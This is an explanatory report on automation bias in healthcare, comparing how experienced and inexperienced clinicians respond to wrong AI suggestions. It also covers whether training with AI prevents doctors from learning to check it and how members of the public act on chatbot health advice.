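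The younger doctor also receives 38 correct answers a week, some of which will prevent mistakes. At the Kenyan clinics, such help reduced diagnostic errors. A doctor who never opens the tool gets none of this help. Strictly, under-reliance means rejecting correct output, so never using the tool doesn't count, but the patient may be no better off than if the doctor had rejected a correct answer.

Experienced doctors might gain less from AI, as they did in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial. Among British GPs who used generative AI, 83% of those aged 35 or under said it had reduced their workload, while about half of those aged 56 or over said it had not. The older GPs may use it for different tasks, have had less practice with it, or judge the time saved more accurately, since clinicians in the Hawaii pilot seem to have overestimated it.

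Experience does less to prevent gaps in recent knowledge. A doctor who qualified 35 years ago may recognise a rare disease at once but not know about a treatment approved last spring. A look-up tool could be most useful to that doctor, provided they read the source as well as the answer.

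## Does experience protect clinicians from AI errors?

In most experiments, experienced clinicians follow wrong AI advice less often than inexperienced ones, but they still follow much of it. In one mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Skill at the specific task seems to protect clinicians better than years of practice. It is unclear whether age itself matters.

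### Wrong ratings in mammography

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast findings. Radiologists use the category to decide what happens next, such as a biopsy or a routine return visit. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested, but there was no AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

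| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 misleading cases, inexperienced radiologists averaged two or three correct ratings, moderately experienced radiologists three, and very experienced radiologists five or six. The moderately experienced group was only five percentage points more accurate than the inexperienced group. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average.

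Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly readers leaned towards the supposed AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to a needless biopsy. Moderate experience did help on this measure. The "degree of bias" averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

The experiment had no round without advice, so it can't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got wrong alone, or how much the correct suggestions helped them. If the 12 cases were harder than the others, the table overstates the harm. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

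Even so, the figures are discouraging for a hospital that relies on senior staff to catch juniors' mistakes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were wrong in about 80% of cases and very experienced readers in about 55%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 44% of these cases. The true figure would probably be higher, because both would have seen the same wrong suggestion.

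### Ear infections and a fictitious AI

Unlike the mammography experiment, a Swedish study recorded each participant's diagnosis before showing them any advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it without acute infection. They then saw the same images in a new order, with probability scores from a made-up AI that favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of them. Average accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

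The researchers used two indexes to describe how people responded when they and the AI disagreed:

- **Automation bias** covers cases where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. Participants gave up 174 right answers and kept 148, and dividing the first number by the second gives an index of about 1.2.
- **Detrimental algorithmic aversion** covers cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. Participants kept 746 wrong answers and corrected 784, which gives an index just under 1.

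A lower score is better on both indexes. An index of 1 means that people made the wrong choice half the time, so the indexes can be converted into the resistance and adoption measures from the CORA experiment. The percentages below are approximate because the published indexes are rounded.

| Clinical experience | Automation bias index | Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | Aversion index | Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right |
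|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 42% | 1.1 | 48% |
| 5 years or less | 1.2 | 45% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 6 to 10 years | 1.1 | 48% | 0.75 | 57% |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 53% | 0.68 | 60% |

In a study by Hedman and colleagues, incorrect AI suggestions reduced the accuracy of the most experienced doctors about as much as that of students. On the three misleading images, the doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, and the students' fell from 35% to 17%. The doctors remained more accurate mainly because they started from a higher level. The paper concludes that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", because their automation bias index was below 1, but an index of 0.9 means that they gave up nearly half of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

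The experienced doctors were also more willing to accept correct advice. This suggests they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, not just more resistant to advice in general.

These differences are less certain than they look in the table. Only 34 doctors had 11 or more years' experience, so their results with wrong advice come from just 102 decisions. The three images with wrong advice were also harder than the rest, even without AI. And participants changed 9% of their right answers when the AI gave the same answer, so some of the switching must have been guesswork or second thoughts.

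### Trainees and qualified staff

The sharpest contrast comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 radiology residents received written reports of 15 invented breast cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right for some residents and wrong for others. Half were in their first three years of training. The others were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

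Junior residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimates were correct, but in only 45.3% when they were wrong. Senior residents chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively. The juniors' results were most worrying when the invented patient had cancer and the AI underestimated the risk. In those cases they chose correctly only 48% of the time, down from 92%. After adjusting for the type of case, senior residents had 91% lower odds of following a wrong estimate than junior residents (odds ratio 0.09).

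This may be close to the most protection that experience can give. The residents read descriptions of the findings and did not have to interpret images themselves. The wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the correct ones, so a resident who knew what the described findings meant could see that the estimate didn't fit them. Senior residents typically gave the wrong estimates the lowest confidence rating, 1 out of 5, while juniors gave them 3.

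Qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them, had a smaller advantage over students. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each person received three examinations from a set of 21. They answered first without the AI, then after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced it, and finally after seeing its yes-or-no verdict. The AI was a real system, but it got only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

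| Participants | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | +14.7 points | −4.3 points |

Students said the verdict had changed their mind in 32.7% of cases and radiographers in 19.3%, a statistically significant difference. However, the students gained no more from correct advice, and the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The final results with wrong advice come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and many participants viewed the X-rays on their phones.

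Comparisons between trainees and experienced clinicians can rest on too few decisions to be reliable, as a study of autism diagnosis shows. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines behaviours in a child's notes that match the diagnostic criteria, then suggests whether the child has autism. Twenty-one clinicians each assessed four real cases, two of them with the software. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training were correct in none of four decisions and fully trained clinicians in four of six. When it was right, the trainees were correct in 11 of 16 decisions and the trained clinicians in nine of 16.

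The contrast between the groups is statistically significant, but six of the ten decisions with wrong advice concerned the same child. The researchers had mistakenly left the diagnosis in that child's notes. Without that case, each group made only two decisions with wrong advice. The trained clinicians' result with correct advice might be a sign of under-reliance, and Leroy and colleagues suggest that healthy scepticism may sometimes go too far. But with so few decisions, chance or differences between the cases could explain that result equally well.

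### Who gains most from correct advice

If inexperienced clinicians lose most from wrong advice, they might also gain most from correct advice, because they have more mistakes to correct. The clearest example of both comes from a small study of a commercial AI product that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the scans had at least one false alarm from the AI.

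Three of the radiologists were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI, but its false alarms also influenced them strongly. In 30 readings of spots the AI had wrongly marked, they were certain there was no aneurysm 19 times without the AI and seven times with it. They recommended follow-up MRI scans nine times without the AI and 21 times with it.

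The three very experienced radiologists dismissed the false alarms with certainty 19 times out of 30, whether or not they had the AI. They found 94% of the aneurysms alone and 97% with the AI, so the main benefit to them was speed. Their average reading time fell from 154 seconds to 118.

With the AI, the residents made about 11 more correct detections and 12 more needless MRI recommendations. That seems worthwhile, since a missed aneurysm can kill. The balance would look worse in an ordinary clinic, where only about 2% of people have an aneurysm. Nearly all the scans would be of people without one, for whom the AI could add only false alarms.

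Other studies only partly support the idea that beginners gain most. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) tested 231 doctors from Turkish emergency departments. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The doctors said whether each of 20 chest X-rays showed one, then saw the AI's markings and said whether they would order a CT scan. The AI was right every time, so the study shows only how doctors responded to correct advice.

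Recent graduates responded most to the AI's markings, wanting a CT scan in 9.2% of cases before seeing them and 34.4% afterwards. Among doctors with ten or more years' experience, the figure rose from 5.1% to 19.4%. A larger response doesn't always help more. Among general practitioners, for example, CT orders rose by 37 percentage points for large, obvious pneumothoraces, which most doctors had already spotted. For subtle ones, orders rose most among emergency medicine specialists, by 43 percentage points.

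The share of subtle cases that doctors either recognised or sent for a scan rose by 29 to 32 percentage points among general practitioners, residents and specialists alike. However, 30.2% of the answers contradicted each other, so these figures need caution. The questionnaire had no option for doctors who decided to order a scan because of the AI. When Cırıl and colleagues excluded the contradictory answers, the overall rise in CT orders fell from 18.6 points to 5.1.

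In the eardrum study, too, correct advice raised accuracy by similar amounts at every level of experience, between 14 and 17 points. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, however, found a gain only among less experienced doctors. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, reports that several studies found larger gains among less experienced readers, though many had only one reader at a given level. An older review of chest imaging, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, found that studies disagreed on whether less experienced readers gained more.

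The evidence that wrong advice misleads beginners more than experienced clinicians is therefore stronger than the evidence that correct advice helps them more. Keeping AI away from beginners would still deprive them of its benefits. In the eardrum study, every group would have gained overall from an AI that was right more than about 56% of the time, if its effect per image had stayed the same.

### Years of practice and skill at the task

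*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest reason to doubt that years of practice matter much. The study examined how AI help affected 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience didn't reliably predict how much a radiologist would benefit, and neither did subspecialty or familiarity with AI tools. This result concerns the overall effect of AI help, so experience could still affect how well radiologists resist wrong advice.

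Experience also made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, although few of its participants were experienced doctors.

One explanation is that years in practice are a poor measure of skill. A doctor can work for 20 years and seldom look closely at an eardrum. When doctors in the pneumothorax study gave a definite answer without AI, those with four to ten years' experience detected 91% of cases, while those with ten or more years detected 83%. In a wound-care experiment with 210 participants, Kücking and colleagues found that physicians, people with a certificate in wound care and people who were better at the diagnostic task agreed less often with wrong AI recommendations.

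This would also explain why the senior radiology residents did so well after only a few years. They had recently trained specifically in the task the researchers tested. Clinicians who can work out the answer themselves can compare it with the AI's suggestion, but otherwise they may have no better option than to follow the AI.

Experience may offer less protection when the AI misses something. Most of these experiments tested wrong suggestions or false alarms, which give an expert something to reject. When using AI, even the experienced readers in the NHS mammography study found fewer of the cancers it missed than they had found without it. That study had no inexperienced group, so it can't show whether beginners would have done worse.

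### Does age itself matter?

These experiments provide evidence about experience, not age. In the aneurysm study, the inexperienced radiologists were aged 26 to 30 and the very experienced ones 36 to 50, so the effects of age and experience can't be separated. Hedman and colleagues asked participants for their years of clinical work but not their age. Rainey and colleagues recorded age but compared only students with qualified staff. In the autism study, only four of the 21 participants were over 40.

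In the study of radiology residents, wrong estimates were associated with a 32-point drop in accuracy among juniors and a drop of about one point among seniors. The two groups were at different stages of the same kind of training, so they were probably only a few years apart in age and belonged to nearly the same generation. This is indirect evidence that susceptibility can differ greatly between clinicians of similar age, but it doesn't rule out an effect of age later in a career.

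Research on attitudes doesn't settle the question either. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study from Northern Ireland, cites a review by Lambert and colleagues that found no consensus on whether age affects health professionals' acceptance of AI. Some papers in that review suggested that younger people trust AI more readily, while others found no link. Even a clear link would not show which clinicians follow wrong AI advice, because people's trust in a tool poorly predicts how they use it.

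Researchers could separate the effect of age from that of inexperience by giving the same wrong AI advice to first-year residents who entered medicine at different ages. They would also need to compare how well the residents did the task without AI. If 40-year-old beginners were as easy to mislead as 26-year-old ones, inexperience would be a more likely cause than age.

Such a study would still not rule out a cohort effect. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment learned to read mammograms long before today's AI tools existed, so later generations may not develop the same partial resistance, even after equally long careers.

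## Can doctors who train with AI learn to check it?

It is not yet clear, because no study appears to have tested whether doctors who trained with AI catch fewer of its mistakes than doctors who trained without it. The closest evidence is on whether people can do a task alone after learning it with AI. Software engineers did worse, but a few young endoscopists did better. How people use AI while learning seems to make a large difference.

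### The never-skilling argument

In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), the physician Rachael Bedard says she uses AI in her practice all the time. She is confident that she has mastered what doctors do, but less sure that she can keep up with the facts. She worries about her students and residents, who are still acquiring that mastery.

Bedard's worry fits the never-skilling argument. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same skill as making one, and doctors acquire that skill by struggling with cases themselves. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) applies the argument to chest pain. In a US study of 42.6 million emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. More than half of patients had causes unrelated to the heart. The doctor's first task is therefore to think of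 several explanations. If AI lists them every time, trainees learn to compare explanations but never practise producing them.

Suppose the AI's list of possible diagnoses leaves out a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. A trainee can rule out every item on the list and still miss the tear, because nothing on the screen suggests it. To notice the omission, the trainee would need to be able to write the list without the AI.

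The argument is weaker for checks that don't need that reasoning, such as looking up the right dose of a drug. But clinicians who are better at a task tend to resist wrong advice about it, which supports the link between doing a task and being able to check it.

Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, call never-skilling potentially "more insidious" than deskilling. It would also be harder to detect. Researchers measured the fall in adenoma detection in Poland by comparing the endoscopists' results with their earlier ones, but a trainee who has always worked with AI has no such baseline.

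There is no direct evidence yet. According to Developments Today, the warning about never-skilling in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper is based on learning theory and early warning signs, not on proof that it is widespread in medical education.

### The trial with software engineers

People debating AI in medicine often cite evidence from programming. Lenharo, for example, discusses the Polish colonoscopy study alongside a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

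The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill closest to checking an AI's work. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

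The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and found six patterns.

| Use of the AI assistant | Participants | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it find errors or confirm that the code was right | 4 | 24% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |
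| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

Participants who left the checking to the AI scored lowest, while those who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable from the start.

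The trial is also an imperfect model of medical training. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so they resembled a consultant learning a new technique more than a student learning medicine. Participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing, whereas a medical trainee meets the same problem many times over several years. The trainee might pick up later what they skipped at first, or the losses might build up. An experiment lasting about an hour cannot show which happens.

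Other experiments suggest that AI can help or harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test. Those who had used an AI assistant beforehand, but not during the test, scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among participants who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

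The same paper reports a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. That would move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people also improved less when AI help replaced their own reasoning.

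Participants in all these comparisons chose for themselves what to ask, which is the same weakness the six patterns have. But in every comparison, the learners most at risk were those who asked for the answer before trying to find it.

### Tests of medical trainees

Much of the research on trainees measures their performance while they are using AI. In one trial described in *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training*, trainees with computer-aided detection (CADe) had an adenoma detection rate 13 percentage points higher than trainees without it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that AI raised trainees' accuracy on brain MRI scans from 30% to 55%.

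Oettl and colleagues argue that AI can "upskill" trainees. They cite *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), in which eight radiology residents scored lung damage on 150 chest X-rays. With AI, the residents made fewer errors and their agreement with each other was 22% higher. These gains are useful for patients, but they don't show that the residents learned anything. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist interviewed by Lenharo, said that people who perform well with AI are "basically borrowing skills" from it.

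In a French study, Chassagnon and colleagues also tested residents after taking the AI away. They divided eight radiology residents into a group that used software to mark findings on chest X-rays and a control group that read the same X-rays without it. According to *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, accuracy rose from 81% to 86% with the software, then returned to its original level without it. Afterwards, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The residents had apparently learned nothing lasting from the software, but there was no sign that it had harmed their learning either. With so few residents, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

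AI may be more useful to trainees as a teacher than as an assistant. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images with AI, with an expert or alone. Afterwards, the residents who trained with AI scored 52 points on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With so few residents, a couple of strong ones could have changed the ranking of the groups.

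The amount of practice may matter too. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes medical students who got better at spotting hip fractures after training with AI on 100 cases. In another trial, students who practised on only 15 chest X-rays did no better with AI than without it. The software in that trial was also less accurate, because it had to identify many different findings.

Trials of ChatGPT as a study aid address a different question. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* (Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) examined what 149 Indian medical students remembered, and *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students* (Kalam, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) examined short-term academic performance. Remembering a drug's side effects does not ensure that a student will suspect them in a patient.

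### Endoscopists who started with CADe

The best medical evidence against never-skilling comes from a Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). It included six endoscopists at one centre, three trained with computer-aided detection (CADe) and three trained without it. Each had to complete at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor performed after training, all without AI.

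| Result without AI | Trained with CADe | Trained without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies with at least one adenoma | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Colonoscopies with at least one sessile lesion (a growth without a stalk) | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Colonoscopies with at least one advanced adenoma | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Median time inspecting the bowel | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The difference in advanced adenomas was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers lacked data on these growths for 27% of patients and inspection times for 38%.

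Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned from frequent alerts to examine the bowel lining closely, and that even false alarms helped because trainees had to check them. That would explain why they took longer over later examinations. It would also fit the idea that people learn from AI when they still have to do the work, since CADe leaves most of the examination to the trainee, including the decision about each marked spot.

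The patients in the two groups were similar in age, sex and reasons for having a colonoscopy, but three doctors in each group are too few to show what caused the difference in adenoma detection. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, 2.9 to 7.6 percentage points, is narrow because it is based on 6,000 patients, and it doesn't account for variation among the six doctors. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three of the others, that result would occur by chance one time in 20.

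Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so two small groups could easily differ by five points. They did not randomly assign doctors to the groups and had no detection rates from the training period, and the trainees had different mentors.

The result is still evidence against the claim that training with AI inevitably leaves doctors unable to work without it. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists studied by Pedersen and colleagues also did no worse after they stopped using CADe, though they were not complete beginners. Neither study provides much evidence about trainees who ask an LLM for a complete diagnosis, which leaves them far less of the work to do.

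### The comparison with keyhole surgery

Some doctors think the fear will pass, as similar fears have before. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health system executive, recalls worrying that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, better technology lets surgeons deal with many of those complications without opening it.

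This is one surgeon's memory, and Chehade offered no figures. A proper test would compare how patients with serious complications fared under surgeons with a lot of training in open surgery and under surgeons with little.

If Chehade is right, the example shows that a skill can lose much of its value while doctors are still arguing about how to preserve it. Teaching an old skill also takes time that trainees could spend on a new one. Schools should identify "legacy competencies" that are no longer worth teaching, according to an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC).

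But keyhole surgeons still operate. They learned a different way of reaching the same organs, and they can see on a screen when an artery is bleeding. If they can't stop the bleeding, they know to call a colleague who can do open surgery. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI may not notice anything wrong, and so has no reason to call anyone. Diagnostic skill is therefore more than a fallback like open surgery, because doctors also need it to notice that the AI has failed.

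Other comparisons have the same flaw. Oettl and colleagues point to the calculator, which freed mathematicians for harder problems. But a calculator does not invent results, so its users mainly have to watch for their own typing mistakes. In AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, says he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind, but drivers usually find out on arrival if their directions were wrong.

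These comparisons would fit much better if AI became so reliable at a task that nobody needed to check it. Even then, doctors might have to manage when the technology was unavailable, as Wachter acknowledges. *Schooled by AI* (Yousry, 2026) describes American residents who had an AI tool but lost power during a mission trip to Uganda.

### Supervisors who know the patient but not the tool

El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) point out in *Deskilling dilemma* that trainees often know more about technology than their teachers, who may have to supervise the use of tools they have not mastered. This may be a change from the usual situation, in which the supervisor knows more than the trainee about everything that matters in a case.

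In a hypothetical case, a resident asks an LLM about a 78-year-old woman who has suddenly become confused. It suggests a urinary infection, and he presents this to his consultant as the likely cause. The resident knows he gave the LLM only the admission note, which did not list the patient's medicines. The consultant doesn't know this, but she has seen many older patients become confused after starting a new drug for bladder problems.

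Between them, the resident and the consultant know enough to catch the mistake. They may still miss it if the resident doesn't mention the LLM, because the consultant will hear a fluent assessment and assume that the resident has already considered the medicines. Supervisors often learn what a trainee doesn't know from gaps and hesitations in a case presentation, but an LLM can fill those gaps without the trainee learning anything.

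*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, describes the same difficulty. Two programmers can produce identical work with AI even if one has used it to practise and the other has used it instead of practising, so it is impossible to tell from their work alone which of them has acquired the skill.

*US Medical Residencies Are Flying Blind on AI Training, National Survey* (2026) reports that directors of internal medicine residency programmes described inconsistent formal teaching about AI, even as residents took up the tools informally. In their review of AI supervision, Abdulnour and colleagues suggest that teachers openly admit they are still learning about AI too. Medical Brief describes this as turning discomfort into "shared inquiry". It might also make trainees more willing to say when they have used AI.

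For now, supervisors who learned to diagnose without AI can catch trainees' mistakes. A doctor who finishes training in 2026 at the age of 30 could still be supervising others in 2060. If never-skilling is real, that doctor will understand the tools better than today's supervisors do but may be worse at judging the case. But if the Polish trainees are typical, the supervisors of 2060 could be better than today's at both.

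### Teaching trainees to reason first

The most common proposal is that trainees should commit to their own answer before they consult AI. Youngjin Cho, who teaches at the University of Georgia School of Medicine, told AAMC that she has written guidance along these lines, under which students should also learn to criticise AI output and reflect on whether it helped them learn. If trainees write down their answer first, supervisors can assess work that the AI did not produce, and trainees can see exactly where the AI's answer differs from theirs.

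Some teachers make students practise checking AI output. Fares Alahdab of the University of Missouri described an exercise in which students decide which parts of the output are accurate and which are invented. This resembles the work they will do as doctors, but students may find errors more easily when they know the exercise contains some.

Others have students work without AI for a while. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly recommend practice sessions without any digital aids. Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies suggest that telling people not to use AI may not be enough. In the first pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite stricter warnings.

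A more flexible method is to teach trainees to notice how they are working. Oettl and colleagues describe two styles, taken from Abdulnour and colleagues. A "centaur" divides the work, for example by asking AI to summarise the research but making the diagnosis alone. A "cyborg" works with AI at every step. In either style, a trainee may reach a "leap of faith", a point where they cannot retrace how the AI got its answer. They should then stop and evaluate the answer before going on.

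None of these proposals comes with a trial showing that it works. The AAMC article presents them as what individual teachers do or recommend, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on AI and deskilling. The experiments outside medicine indirectly support reasoning before consulting AI, since the people who learned least had mostly asked it for answers. General teaching about AI may not be enough, since planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

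Keeping AI from trainees for too long could also do harm, because they would lose both a tutor that teaches patiently and practice with tools they will have to supervise. Cottingham reports in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* that educators still disagree about when to introduce AI.

Exams without AI would at least show which trainees can work alone. The programming study found signs that contests that ban AI admit people who use it to support their practice and screen out those who use it as a substitute for it. But multiple-choice questions in medical exams supply the possible diagnoses, just as an AI does, so El Tarhouny and Farghaly want assessments to balance recognising information with generating it.

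A medical school could test the reason-first method fairly cheaply by randomly assigning residents on the same rotation either to write down a diagnosis before opening the AI or to use it whenever they liked. Six months later, the school would test whether the residents in each group had learned to diagnose new cases alone and to pick out the wrong diagnoses in a set made by AI.

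## Do patients check what AI tells them, and does age matter?

Many people who ask AI about their health never discuss the answer with a clinician. In the United States, younger adults use AI for health more than older adults do and are less likely to see a clinician afterwards, partly because they have more trouble getting an appointment. It is unclear which age group is better at spotting a wrong answer.

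### Use of AI for health questions

In four national surveys, between 25% and 34% of US adults said they ask AI about their health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, describe a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. KFF, a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March (KFF, 2026) and 2,480 in May (KFF, 2026). Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey of more than 5,500. The results differ partly because the surveys defined use differently.

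| Survey | Dates | What counted as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | "Ever use AI chatbots" for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| KFF, first poll | February–March 2026 | Sought physical or mental health advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, second poll | May 2026 | Use AI for health information and advice at least monthly | 29% |
| Gallup | October–December 2025 | Have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |

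From Pew's list of eight reasons, 25% of adults chose "to figure out what's causing symptoms" and 15% chose "to help decide whether to go to a doctor". KFF's monthly figure has risen from 17% in June 2024. All four surveys may undercount AI use, because search engines now show AI summaries to people who didn't ask for them.

### Acting without a clinician

In KFF's first poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice said they followed up with a doctor or other clinician. Among those who had used it for mental health advice, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional. Skipping a follow-up isn't necessarily a mistake, since few people need a doctor to confirm advice about a mild cold.

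In a Gallup survey, 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said its information or advice had led them to skip seeing a clinician in that time. The survey can't show how many of them needed the visit. In the same group, 11% said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe, but this leaves out any unsafe advice they didn't recognise.

Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the AI's accuracy, so at least ten of every 14 who skipped a visit did so without strongly trusting it. Trust seems to predict patients' behaviour as poorly as it predicts clinicians'.

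KFF's second report suggests that confidence in judging health information may explain why few users of social media and AI check it against another source. But KFF asked only social media users about checking, and AI users may behave differently. Of the social media users, 36% said they consulted a clinician at least most of the time.

### The Oxford trial of chatbots and the public

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help people judge symptoms. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from treating themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual resources, which for most people meant a search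 engine.

The results below come from Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual resources | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse at identifying the condition than people without one, and no better at choosing what to do. The choice of action matters more for safety, because someone who mistakes a brain haemorrhage for a migraine but calls an ambulance will still reach hospital.

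The models named at least one relevant condition in only 65% to 73% of actual conversations, because participants often left out important details. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who consulted GPT-4o about the same brain haemorrhage. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised seeking immediate care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

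By these figures, even when a chatbot named a relevant condition, participants failed to identify one at least 47% of the time. Under-reliance explains only part of this. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the replies often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. A participant who picked the wrong suggestion from such a reply accepted bad advice as well as ignoring good advice.

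*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes the gap to a lack of history-taking, the questions a doctor asks before making a diagnosis. It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis. People who type their symptoms into a chatbot have to guess which details matter unless it asks them questions.

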